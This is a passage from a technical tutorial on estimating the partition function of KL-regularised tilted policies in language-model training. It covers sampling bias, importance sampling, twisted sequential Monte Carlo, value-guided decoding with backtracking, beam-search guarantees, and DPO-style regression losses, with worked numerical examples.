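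| β | True log Z | Typical ceiling with 16 samples | Samples needed for a standard deviation equal to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 67,000 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 50 | 17.7 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At β = 0.1, the true value of log Z is 50, but 16 samples typically give an estimate of about 15. Nearly all of Z comes from responses with rewards near 10, because the tilted policy's mean reward is 1/β, but the reference policy produces a reward of 10 or more only about once in 10²³ draws.

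Matrenok and colleagues estimate that a usable estimate at this β needs about 10⁴⁰ samples, rounding down considerably from exp(100), which is about 3 × 10⁴³. If we only want the logarithm, the estimate would start to be roughly right at around 10²³ samples, once rewards near 10 begin to appear, but even that many is far from feasible.

Repeating the estimate wouldn't reveal the problem, because separate runs of 16 samples would mostly fall within 5 or 6 of one another while all being about 35 too low. The formula v/(2n) only works when v/n is well below 1, and here it gives a bias of about 10⁴².

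The number of samples needed depends on the standard deviation of the rewards divided by β. In the earlier example, the rewards had a standard deviation of 1.80 for the tax answers and 0.22 for the limericks. If both sets of rewards are roughly normal and β = 0.5, an estimate of the limerick prompt's Z from 16 samples has a standard deviation of about 12% of Z. The tax prompt would need about 425,000 samples just to bring that figure down to 100%.

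Matrenok and colleagues argue that any reward distribution with a right tail causes the same problem, so they replace rewards with quantiles. A firm upper limit on the reward helps a great deal, though. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, v can't exceed about 5,500 at β = 0.1 or 37 at β = 0.2.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many mathematics and coding tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a success rate p,

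Z = (1 − p) + p·exp(1/β).

For p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, each success contributes exp(10), or about 22,000, and each failure contributes 1, so Z is about 1,102 and log Z is 7.0. An estimate from 16 samples depends only on how many of them succeed.

| Successes in 16 | Probability | log Ẑ | β log Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 15% | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 3 or more | 4% | 8.3 or more | 0.83 or more |

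The average of log Ẑ is 4.2, so the bias is 2.8. Almost all of the bias comes from runs in which no sample succeeds. When at least one sample succeeds, the estimate is usually within 0.1 of the true value of 0.70 on the reward scale.

A run with no successes gives impossible targets. If a correct answer later turns up in the training data, its target is r − β log Ẑ = 1, which requires its probability to rise by a factor of exp(10). Correct answers have a total probability of 0.05, so this total would have to rise to about 1,100. With the true normaliser, the factor is 20 and the total is just under 1.

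The number of samples, n, therefore has to be of the order of 1/p. The chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−np). This is more than a third at n = 1/p and falls to 5% at n = 3/p, which is 60 samples for p = 0.05. With 60 samples that include a success, the estimate of β log Z has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

The requirement eventually stops growing as successes get rarer. Below a success rate of about 1 in 22,000, successes contribute less to Z than failures do, and an estimate of 0 for log Z is nearly right.

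When a reward has only a few possible values, simple counting reliably estimates how often the common ones occur. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that it can do so for every value, but a small sample often misses the rare, high-reward values, which determine Z when β is small.

### Errors on real mathematics problems

Hard prompts like this are common. Cheng and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to generate 24 responses to each of 16,254 mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer in a readable format received 0.1, and anything else received 0. For each prompt, they computed a limit on the error in log Z that should hold at least 95% of the time. The table gives the average limit for β = 0.2.

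| Correct responses out of 24 | Share of prompts | Limit with 8 samples | With 24 | With 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 37% | 3.91 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 2 to 5 | 19% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| 6 to 11 | 6% | 1.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 12 to 23 | 19% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 19% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All prompts | 100% | 2.27 | 1.46 | 1.30 |

These are limits, not measured errors, so the typical error is smaller. Still, for more than a third of the prompts, 24 samples can't rule out an error of 2.9 in log Z, which would make every target probability wrong by a factor of 18. Using a fixed number of samples per prompt is also wasteful, because the easiest prompts have a tighter limit with 8 samples than the hardest have with 32. It would be better to stop early on easy prompts and keep sampling the hard ones, as long as the stopping rule doesn't depend on getting a success (stopping at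 the first success makes Ẑ too high on average).

The samples made up 60% of all the responses generated in the main experiment. Using more of them seemed to help, since the trained model's average accuracy rose from 42.4% with 8 samples per prompt to 45.3% with 32.

### Importance sampling

If the reference policy rarely writes the responses that matter, we can sample from another policy q that writes them more often, and correct for the change:

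Ẑ = (1/n)·Σ_i [π_ref(y_i|x)/q(y_i|x)]·exp(r_i/β).

This estimate is still unbiased, provided q can produce every response that the reference policy can. Its variance would be zero if q were the tilted policy, because every term would then equal Z. A partly trained policy is a natural choice for q, since training moves it toward the tilted policy.

Even a crude proposal q can help. If q gives each of A to D a probability of 0.25, the four possible terms are 2.0, 3.3, 4.4 and 4.0. The relative variance at β = 1 falls from 1.64 to 0.07, so reaching the same accuracy takes about a twentieth as many samples.

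The normaliser is much harder to estimate for long responses, because the probability ratio is a product over tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 200 tokens, the sum of these logarithms has a standard deviation of 2.8, and if the sum is roughly normal, the ratio alone has a relative variance of about 3,000. Zhang notes that these ratios accumulate along long responses and that training algorithms often clip them, which introduces bias. Clipping the large ratios here would make Ẑ too low.

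The denominator must also use the sampler's actual probabilities. Zhang points out that text-generation software can give slightly different probabilities from training software, even with identical weights, because of quantisation and other numerical differences.

### Reusing samples and policies from training

Training often makes several passes over the same prompt. If the reference policy is fixed, samples from every pass can go into one average. Cheng and colleagues collect their 24 reference responses this way, four in each of six passes, and then freeze the estimate.

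It is important to average Ẑ across visits before taking the logarithm. In the pass-or-fail example, ten visits with 16 samples each give 160 samples, and the chance that none succeeds is about 0.03%. Averaging log Ẑ instead would leave the expected estimate at 4.2, however many visits there were.

Pooling stops working if the reference policy changes between visits, because the old samples then estimate the wrong normaliser. Samples from the current policy need importance weights before they can be added to the pool.

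Deliberately changing the reference policy can also be useful. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds of training with penalty β, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, have the same optimum as one round with penalty β/N. The normaliser for β/N is then the product of the N rounds' normalisers. For normal rewards, ten rounds at β = 1 replace the impossible estimate at β = 0.1. The ten values of log Z rise from 0.5 to 9.5 in steps of 1 and add up to 50. With 16 samples per round, the estimated total is too low by about 0.5 on average and has a standard deviation of about 1.

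So 160 samples can replace roughly 10²³ direct ones, but only if each round's policy is exactly the tilted policy for that round. A real training run only approximates these policies, and errors in the early rounds carry over into the later ones.

### Variational lower bounds

Another approach avoids averaging exponentials. As derived earlier, the KL-regularised objective of any policy π falls short of β log Z by β·KL(π ‖ π_tilt), so every policy gives a lower bound:

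β log Z ≥ E_π[r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

To estimate the right-hand side, we draw responses from π and average the reward minus the penalty. A few dozen samples are usually enough because we average the rewards themselves rather than exp(r/β). For the four responses at β = 1, the reference policy gives a bound of 0.75, and a policy that picks each response 25% of the time gives 1.19. The true value is 1.23.

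In the normal case at β = 0.1, the true value of β log Z is 5, but 16 reference samples give an estimate of about 1.5. Suppose training has raised the average reward to 3 with the smallest possible KL divergence, 4.5. The lower bound on β log Z is then 3 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 2.55. This is far below 5, but it is above 1.5, so the sampled estimate must be too low.

The bound's weakness is that we don't know its gap, β·KL(π ‖ π_tilt). A policy that always gives the same good answer can have a high average reward but a loose bound, as happened with D.

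### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds K responses in parallel, like beam search, but it chooses which ones to continue at random. "Twisted" refers to a function ψ that estimates, for each partial response, the average of exp(r/β) over its possible endings. With the reference policy proposing tokens, one step works as follows:

1. Extend each partial response by a token.
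2. Give it a weight equal to its new ψ divided by its old ψ. For a finished response, use exp(r/β) itself as the new ψ.
3. Record the average of the K weights.
4. Draw K partial responses to continue, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

The estimate of Z is the product of the recorded averages. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) shows that this kind of estimate is unbiased.

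In an example with K = 4 and β = 1, A and B begin with token X, and C and D begin with token Y. Suppose our rough guesses for ψ are 1.5 after X and 8 after Y (the exact values are 1.64 and 10.56), and we set ψ to 1 before the first token. The first draws are X, X, X and Y, with weights of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 8, which average 3.13. Y has 64% of the total weight, so the redraw might give Y, Y, Y and X. These continue to C, C, D and A, with weights of 0.92, 0.92, 2.51 and 0.67, which average 1.26. The estimate of Z is the product of the two averages, 3.93, and the true value is 3.43.

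Errors in ψ don't bias Ẑ, because each guess multiplies the weight at one step and divides it at the next, but they do add noise. If ψ is too low for the opening of a rare, excellent response, that opening will probably disappear at the redraw. On long responses, repeated redraws can also leave all K responses with the same opening, which makes them much less informative than K independent samples.

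Because Ẑ is unbiased, log Ẑ is again too low on average. The paper pairs this lower bound with an upper bound, the average of log Ẑ over runs that include one exact sample from the target distribution. With a good ψ, both bounds approach log Z as K grows.

Ordinary sampling is a special case with a single step, so the pass-or-fail example shows the effect. For the upper bound, one of the n samples comes from the tilted policy, which almost always succeeds.

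| Samples | Average lower estimate | True log Z | Average upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 6.97 | 7.01 | 7.04 |

The upper bound requires an exact sample from the tilted policy, which we usually can't get. If rewards have a known maximum, rejection sampling can provide such a sample. We draw responses from the reference policy and accept each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). This takes exp(r_max/β)/Z draws on average, or about 20 in this example. The number can be impractical when the tilted policy is far from the reference, and the method doesn't work if rewards have no maximum. Both bounds hold only for averages over many runs, so the estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of log Z.

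### Checking an estimate

The following checks use little more than the samples themselves:

1. **Double n.** Compute log Ẑ from n samples, draw n more, and recompute it from all 2n. A single prompt is too noisy to judge by, so average the change over a few hundred prompts. If the bias is shrinking as 1/n, the average rise is about equal to the bias that remains at 2n. For prompts like the pass-or-fail example, the averages at 16, 32 and 64 samples are 4.2, 5.7 and 6.6, so 64 is not yet enough.
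2. **Find the largest sample's share.** Divide the largest exp(r_i/β) by the sum of all of them. If one sample supplies more than half, the estimate depends mainly on luck. With normal rewards at β = 0.1, the largest of 16 samples typically supplies over 90%.
3. **Compare with a trained policy.** If one is available, calculate its average reward minus β times its KL divergence on the same prompts. If this is clearly higher than β log Ẑ, the estimate is too low.

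The share can look perfect when the estimate is badly wrong. If all 16 samples fail, each contributes one sixteenth of the sum, and log Ẑ is 0 instead of 7. Doubling n also misses the problem 44% of the time on such a prompt, because the next 16 samples may all fail too.

For pass-or-fail rewards, a confidence limit on the success rate reflects the uncertainty more accurately. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate up to 17%. At β = 0.1, log Z could be anywhere from 0 to 8.2. A prompt with a range that wide needs more samples, a better proposal or a training method that doesn't use its normaliser.

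## Using approximate values to guide generation step by step

Drawing complete responses and scoring them afterwards wastes most of the work when good responses are rare. The alternative is to steer the reference policy while it writes, so that each token appears with its probability under the tilted policy. This requires the value of a partial response s, the average over its possible endings that ψ estimated in twisted sequential Monte Carlo:

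V(s) = E_{y ~ π_ref}[exp(r(x, y)/β) | y starts with s].

The tilted probability of the next token a is then

π_tilt(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·V(s + a) / V(s),

where s + a is s with the token added. The denominator is a local normaliser, the sum of π_ref(a|s)·V(s + a) over the vocabulary. Before the first token, V is Z(x), and for a finished response it is exp(r/β). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens cancels every value in between and leaves π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β)/Z(x).

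In the earlier example with opening tokens X and Y, V is 1.64 after X and 10.56 after Y. The reference policy writes Y first 20% of the time, so the tilted policy writes Y first with probability 0.2 × 10.56/3.43 = 0.616. After Y, the tilted policy continues to D with probability 0.25 × 20.09/10.56 = 0.475. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 0.293, which is D's probability under the tilted policy.

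*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how much step-by-step guidance can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose every token of a 100-token response should become twice as likely. Sampling whole responses from the reference policy and accepting or rejecting each would take about 2^100 attempts, whereas choosing token by token takes about two attempts per token. But the value before the first token is Z itself, so exact values are at least as hard to compute as the normaliser, and in practice all methods approximate them.

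### What a partial response is worth

The easiest substitute for V is the reward model's score for the unfinished text. But Bradley-Terry training compares only complete responses, so the loss doesn't determine the scores of unfinished ones. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite their own earlier finding that these scores can be arbitrary. For example, a network might give a low score to any text that stops mid-sentence, however well it could have ended.

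Training on partial responses doesn't necessarily help. One method cuts both responses in each comparison to the same length and assumes that the winner's opening beats the loser's. Rashid and colleagues give a counterexample with three comparisons. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad responses that share the best response's opening. That opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so the model scores it 0.69 below the mediocre response's opening.

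Another method, controlled decoding, trains a network to predict the average reward a partial response will receive if the reference policy finishes it. Suppose opening P is equally likely to end with a reward of 6 or −6, and opening Q always ends with 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding scores Q higher, although only P can lead to the best response. Rashid and colleagues recommend scoring each opening by the reward of its best possible completion instead.

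The tilted policy needs neither of these. On the scale of the rewards, the correct value is β log V. Like β log Z, it moves from the average reward towards the highest as β falls. The table assumes that the reference policy generates P and Q equally often.

| Value used | P | Q | Chance of P at β = 1 | Chance of P at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 4 | 2% | 27% |
| β log V | 5.3 at β = 1, 3.4 at β = 4 | 4 | 79% | 46% |
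| Best reward | 6 | 4 | 88% | 62% |

Values must depend on the reference policy when the goal is to sample from the tilted policy. Otherwise, an opening with a one-in-a-million chance of ending well would get the same value as one that always ends well. Rashid and colleagues argue that values should not depend on the reference policy, since that is the policy we are trying to improve, which makes sense if the goal is to find the single highest-scoring response.

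FaRMA learns to score a partial response by its best completion, without searching for that completion. Training alternates between the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a squared penalty on the gap between a partial response's score and the highest score among its one-token extensions. If the gap is zero at every length, each partial response's score equals that of its best completion. Training applies the penalty only to the openings of preferred responses, so the scores of other partial responses depend on how well the network generalises.

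FaRMA's main advantage is speed. A conventional reward model must run once for every candidate token at every step, whereas FaRMA scores the whole vocabulary in one run. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, average generation time fell from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds. The paper describes FaRMA's quality as competitive with earlier guided generation and with methods that retrain the language model.

To learn V itself, we can draw complete responses from the reference policy, cut them at random points, and train a network with a squared loss to predict exp(r/β) from the text before the cut. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction that minimises this loss is V. As with estimates of Z, a network trained without the rare, high-reward responses will give values that are too low when β is small. Estimating V during generation avoids the training but requires a lot of computation.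 With 10 candidate tokens per step and 16 random completions of each, a 200-token response takes 32,000 completions.

### Ignoring the distant future

Some rewards are sums over tokens, so a partial response already has part of its reward. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) use such a reward in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*. They compute a response's log-probability after a prompt that introduces it as an example of excellent reasoning, and again after a prompt that introduces it as an example of wrong reasoning. The difference is the reward, so the method needs no reward model.

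V is then the product of exp(reward so far/α), where α plays the role of β, and a future correction, which is the average of exp(remaining reward/α) over all completions. Contrastive beam search sets the future correction to 1. It extends each partial response by K tokens, keeps the highest-scoring extensions, and copies them to refill the beam.

Tan and colleagues bound the resulting error in total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If no token's reward is larger than r_max in size and m tokens remain after the current chunk, the error at that step is at most tanh(m·r_max/α). The bound is loosest at the start and reaches zero at the last chunk. Over a response of T tokens, the total error is at most

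(r_max/α)·T(T − K)/(2K),

which is roughly K times smaller than the bound for choosing one token at a time.

These bounds are too loose to guarantee anything for long responses. With T = 1,000, K = 50 and r_max/α = 0.1, the total bound is 950, but total variation can't exceed 1. The bound for a single step is above 0.9 whenever 15 or more tokens remain after the chunk. A tighter version, for prompts that are equally far from the model's normal behaviour, still gives a total of 24. The theorem also describes random sampling, whereas the algorithm always keeps the highest scores and divides them by length.

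The experiments are more encouraging. Tan and colleagues tested four models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and science questions. On the mathematics benchmark, the better of two steering strengths beat ordinary beam search by 3.0 to 8.2 percentage points. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it beat every baseline in 10, tied in one and lost in one. But choosing the better strength after seeing the results inflates these figures. When the same strength was used throughout, the method beat every baseline in 8 combinations with one strength and 6 with the other.

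### How small errors multiply

Two examples from Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling one token at a time can go badly wrong even when the learned value function is nearly right everywhere.

In the first example, the reference policy picks the tokens a, b and c with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The target policy therefore picks a or b with equal probability at each step. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last token is a, the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time. A 100-token response of only a's is then about 105 times as likely as it should be. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. The sampler still produces only acceptable responses, but in the wrong proportions.

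In the second example, the value function lags one token behind. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is set so that 73% of the tokens the tilted policy generates are 1s. The lagging value is never wrong by more than a factor of 2. But it is the same for both next tokens, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and the sampler generates 1 only half the time, like the reference policy.

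Errors don't multiply in this way if the value function is consistent, meaning that each partial response's value equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by π_ref. Such a function is the exact value function for some other reward, so the sampler's error comes only from the difference between the two rewards.

An easy way to test consistency is to take a few hundred partial responses s, sum π_ref(a|s)·V̂(s + a) over every token a in the vocabulary, and divide by V̂(s), where V̂ is the estimated value. The ratio should be 1. In the first example it is 1.05 or 0.95, and in the second it is 1.46 or 0.54. A value function for the wrong reward can also give a ratio of 1 everywhere, so passing this test doesn't show that the values are correct.

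### Beam search can fail with exact values

Keeping several partial responses does not always protect against bad early choices. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which beam search fails even though it ranks partial responses by their exact values.

In the 40-token version of the example, each token is 0 or 1, and the reference policy chooses at random. A response that starts with 1 gets a reward of 0.5. A response that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last 20 tokens are all 0, and no reward otherwise. β is about 0.038.

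For the first 20 tokens, every opening that starts with 1 has about twice the value of every opening that starts with 0, so the beam fills with openings that start with 1. There are 2^19 (524,288) such openings of 20 tokens, and a beam no wider than that ends with a reward of 0.5. The width needed to avoid this doubles with every two tokens added to the response length. Sampling from the tilted policy gives a perfect response one time in three, so ten samples include at least one perfect response 98% of the time.

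Beam search fails here because it looks for a maximum using values that are averages. If it ranked openings by their best possible reward, which is what FaRMA is meant to learn, a beam width of 1 would be enough. The example is also sensitive to β. Lowering β by a little over 5% would give the openings that start with 0 the higher value, and the beam would find a perfect response. The example proves that exact values don't guarantee success, but not that such failures are common. Rohatgi and colleagues note that in other cases beam search finds higher rewards than sampling.

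### Random backtracking

Their remedy, VGB, sometimes deletes tokens. At each partial response s, it does the following:

1. Give each one-token extension the weight π_ref(a|s)·V̂(s + a), as in ordinary step-by-step sampling.
2. Give the option of deleting the last token the weight V̂(s).
3. Stay put with probability 1/2. Otherwise, pick a move at random in proportion to the weights.

After a set number of moves, the algorithm returns the response if it is complete and starts again if it isn't. With exact values, the weights of the extensions add up to V(s), so deleting a token is as likely as adding one. This random walk takes about H² moves to reach a length of H tokens.

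With the extra moves, errors in the intermediate values don't affect the long-run probabilities of complete responses. The walk goes from s to s + a as often as it goes back, so the time it spends at a complete response depends only on π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). For the four responses, suppose we use the rough values from the sequential Monte Carlo example, 1.5 after X and 8 after Y. Sampling in a single pass then starts with Y 57% of the time instead of 62%. With the same values, the complete responses that the walk visits have exactly the tilted probabilities in the long run.

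#### The guarantees

The main theorem assumes that every intermediate value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one and that the final reward is exact. A learned reward model meets the second condition if the target is the policy tilted by that model's own scores, but backtracking then reproduces the model's mistakes. Under these assumptions, backtracking needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, and slightly more moves bring the output as close to the tilted policy as we like. Only about one run in H may end on a complete response, which raises the total to H³, although a known modification brings it back to H². For 200 tokens, H² is 40,000, compared with 200 steps for a single pass.

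A second theorem doesn't need the exact final reward and only requires errors to be small on average over the openings that the tilted policy writes, but its guarantee is much weaker. With H = 200 and ε = 0.1, for 90% of the text the tilted policy writes, the algorithm assigns a probability that is at most about 116,000 times too low. The number of moves grows as H⁵.

Ordinary regression controls a value function's average error on the reference policy's responses, but keeping that error small is not enough to approximate the tilted policy. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a value function whose average error on reference responses shrinks exponentially with length, and prove that no sampler relying on it alone can approximate the tilted policy. This is because the tilted policy favours openings that the reference policy almost never generates. A value function therefore needs testing on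 openings from the steered policy as well as on held-out reference responses.

#### The experiments

The most informative test used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets, 80% of them square. The researchers gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it usually failed to complete correctly, and trained a value function on 10,000 of its attempts. They then drew 3,000 completions with each method.

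| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| One pass, sampling by value | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| One pass, keeping the best of 8 sampled tokens | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Random backtracking | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| Backtracking with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always keeping the best token gives the highest accuracy but tends to produce the same few answers. Backtracking is almost as accurate, and its answers are far more varied. Adding momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which saves most of the steps. In a separate test, however, the walk with momentum matched the target distribution no better than a single pass did.

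That test used 12 difficult openings and the true reward for finished responses. On all 12 openings, ordinary backtracking came closer to the target distribution than a single pass did, and it took 315 to 508 steps. Drawing complete responses until one was correct samples the target exactly, and took 276 to 981 steps. Backtracking needed fewer steps than this on 10 of the 12 openings, but it never cut the number of steps by much more than half.

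Backtracking had a clearer advantage on a synthetic task in which values were hard to learn just before certain tokens and easy to learn just after them. For responses of 32 to 50 tokens, it found correct answers faster than a single pass once the value function had some training, and its advantage grew with response length.

Two tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model. In the first, the model wrote test cases for Python functions, and backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of list lengths from 92.2 to 69.8 with little effect on the variety of answers. In the second, it had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which the model alone managed 6 times in 10,000. Instead of a trained value function, this test used a value of zero once an "e" had appeared, and otherwise a constant between 0.1 and 0.5, raised to the power of the number of tokens left. GPT-4o-mini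 rated the backtracking outputs as more coherent than those of a single pass with the same constraint.

All these responses are short, and the code stops at the first complete response, a stopping rule the theorems don't cover. Generating a 2,000-token response one token at a time would take about 4 million moves. Treating each chunk of 50 tokens as one step would reduce this to about 1,600, if the value function works at that scale.

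### When a filtered beam succeeds

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which beam search works. Its method estimates the probability of each next token from N sampled tokens and ranks partial responses by their total log-probability, not by values. It uses the reward model only to choose among the finished responses.

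He and colleagues add a filter that drops any token whose sampled frequency is below a threshold. With a large vocabulary, some rare tokens are sampled by chance, look more probable than they are, and push the correct opening off the beam. Suppose the correct token has probability 1/C at every step. For C of at least 50, they construct a case in which an unfiltered beam loses the best response at least half the time if the number of samples, N, is at most C²/16 (156 when C = 50). With the filter, N only needs to grow roughly in proportion to C, for a fixed response length and margin.

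The theorem assumes that, at every length, the best response's opening is more probable under the reference policy than any other opening, by a factor that grows with length. Rohatgi and colleagues' counterexample breaks this assumption because all its openings are equally probable. Our four responses break it too, since D has the highest reward and the lowest probability.

| | Random backtracking | Filtered beam search |
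|---|---|---|
| Ranks partial responses by | Estimated value | Estimated probability |
| Main assumption | Values are right to within a constant factor | The best response has the most probable opening at every length |
| Output | Samples from the tilted policy | One high-reward response |
| Work for H tokens, in the main theorem | About H³, or H² when modified | About H³ sampled tokens, multiplied by C and the beam width |

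He and colleagues prove that without their assumption, a beam of width 1 can miss the best response at least three quarters of the time, however many tokens it samples. With the assumption, the best response is the reference policy's most probable one, and a version of the method without a reward model also finds it. The guarantee therefore suits problems where the model already favours the right answer at each step, not those where the reward is supposed to change which response the model favours.

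The method has two other practical limits. The threshold depends on the probability of the correct token, which is unknown in advance, so the practical version sets it to 30% of the highest sampled frequency. The bound on the lost reward also contains the term 2√(ε²/π_ref(y*|x)), where y* is the best response and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses. If the correct token has a probability of 0.8 at each of 40 steps and ε² = 0.01, this term is about 17, although the loss can't exceed 1. He et al. show that, in some hard cases, a loss of this form is unavoidable for their method.

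With the practical version, a 1.7-billion-parameter model got 38.8% of 500 matrix multiplications right, compared with 37.2% for ordinary beam search and 33.2% for best-of-n, and it sampled slightly fewer tokens than either. The lead over ordinary beam search is 8 problems, which could easily be due to chance. The simulations show larger gains, but the correct answer in them is by definition the most probable one, so the main assumption holds by design.

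### Choosing a method

Scoring only complete responses is the sensible default because it needs no value function and ordinary reward models are trained for it. About 100 draws from the reference policy will show roughly how often the policy succeeds. If it succeeds at least 1% of the time, the bracket experiment suggests that steering may save little. An ordinary reward model should not score partial responses unless its scores have been checked against the rewards of random completions of those responses.

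Step-by-step sampling is worth considering when the application needs variety and acceptable responses are too rare to find by sampling complete responses. A single pass is enough if the consistency ratios are very close to 1. When errors look independent, as in the a, b, c example, the distance from the target grows with the error times √H, so a 10% error may be tolerable for 100 tokens but not for 1,000. Backtracking, preferably in chunks, is safer for larger errors or longer responses.

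Beam search makes sense when one good answer is enough and the reference policy already favours that answer's opening. You can check this by drawing a few hundred complete responses to each of several test prompts, taking the highest-scoring ones, and seeing whether beam search would have kept their openings at every length. A reward that stays flat as the beam widens is weaker evidence, as the 40-token counterexample shows.

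## Training objectives that cancel, fix or learn the normaliser

Guiding a fixed language model adds computation to every response it writes. Training puts the reward into the model's weights instead, and a family of methods does this by regression. They all start from the equation for the tilted policy,

β·log( π_tilt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β·log Z(x).

Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of the policy π in training, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The most direct loss is the squared gap between the two sides:

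L = [r(x, y) − β·log Z(x) − β·ℓ(y)]².

Zhang proves that the responses can come from any source that covers every possible response. With such a source, a flexible enough model equals the tilted policy when its loss is zero, so these methods can train on old datasets. The reward model supplies r, and the two language models supply ℓ. Only β log Z is missing, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

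For responses A to D at β = 1, β log Z is 1.23, so the correct values of ℓ are −1.23, −0.23, 0.77 and 1.77.

### Subtracting two responses

Subtracting one response's equation from another's cancels Z, as in the first section. REBEL (2024) turns the difference into a loss:

L = [(r₁ − r₂) − β·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)]².

It needs two scored responses to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no scores. It puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains on human comparisons:

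L = −log σ(β·ℓ_w − β·ℓ_l),

where w is the preferred response and l the rejected one. This is the usual reward-model loss with β·ℓ in place of the score, so one labelled comparison per prompt is enough.

DPO uses only which response won, not the margin. If each pair appears once in the data, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Only the shared weights and the length of training then limit the gap, whereas REBEL sets a definite target for it.

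Neither loss fixes the absolute level of the log-ratios. Take B and C, whose rewards differ by 1. The correct log-ratios are −0.23 and 0.77, but −5 and −4 give the same REBEL loss. The policy would then write B or C less than 0.5% of the time, and otherwise write responses that this pair doesn't constrain. The level would be fixed if the comparisons linked every possible response, because a language model's probabilities always sum to 1, but two responses per prompt are too few to do this.

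A related problem arises when both responses are good. Training can widen the gap between them by making the weaker one less likely, even if the policy should write both more often.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, observed the lost level in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback, and the average log-ratio of the preferred responses fell below zero. The trained model had become less likely than the reference to write the responses it was supposed to learn from. Their remedy adds two squared terms to the DPO loss (which they use without β):

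L = −log σ(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) + [ℓ_w − 1/(2β)]² + [ℓ_l + 1/(2β)]².

Cal-DPO gives the preferred response a positive target and the rejected one a negative target. It requires the same data as DPO and adds one line of code.

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | SLiC | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.1% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 3.2% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 21.7% |
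| Science questions (ARC) | 58.3% | 61.3% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

DPO lowered the model's mathematics score, while Cal-DPO raised it. The version of SLiC tested here raised it almost as much as Cal-DPO, even though it is also a pairwise loss with no absolute targets, so the lost level can't fully explain the difference. Unlike DPO, SLiC stops widening the gap between the two responses once it reaches a set margin, so limiting the gap may account for part of the benefit.

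Cal-DPO's targets also leave out log Z, so they differ from those of the tilted policy. With rewards of ±1/2 and β = 0.1, the target probability of the preferred response is exp(5), or about 148, times its probability under the reference policy. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good (+1/2) and half are bad (−1/2). Then Z is about 74, and the correct factor for a good response is about 2. A larger factor for every good response would push their total probability above 1. A model can still reach a factor of 148 on the few responses in its training data, because each starts with a tiny probability, but this takes probability away from equally good responses outside the data.

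### Setting it to a constant

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, uses a win rate as the reward. For each response, this is the probability of beating a random response from the current policy. Training runs in rounds, and each round's policy is the reference and the opponent for the next. The loss for a single response is

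L = [ℓ(y) − (win rate of y − 1/2)/β]²,

so 1/2 takes the place of β log Z.

Wu and colleagues chose win rates because human preferences can be cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), and no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent a cycle. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

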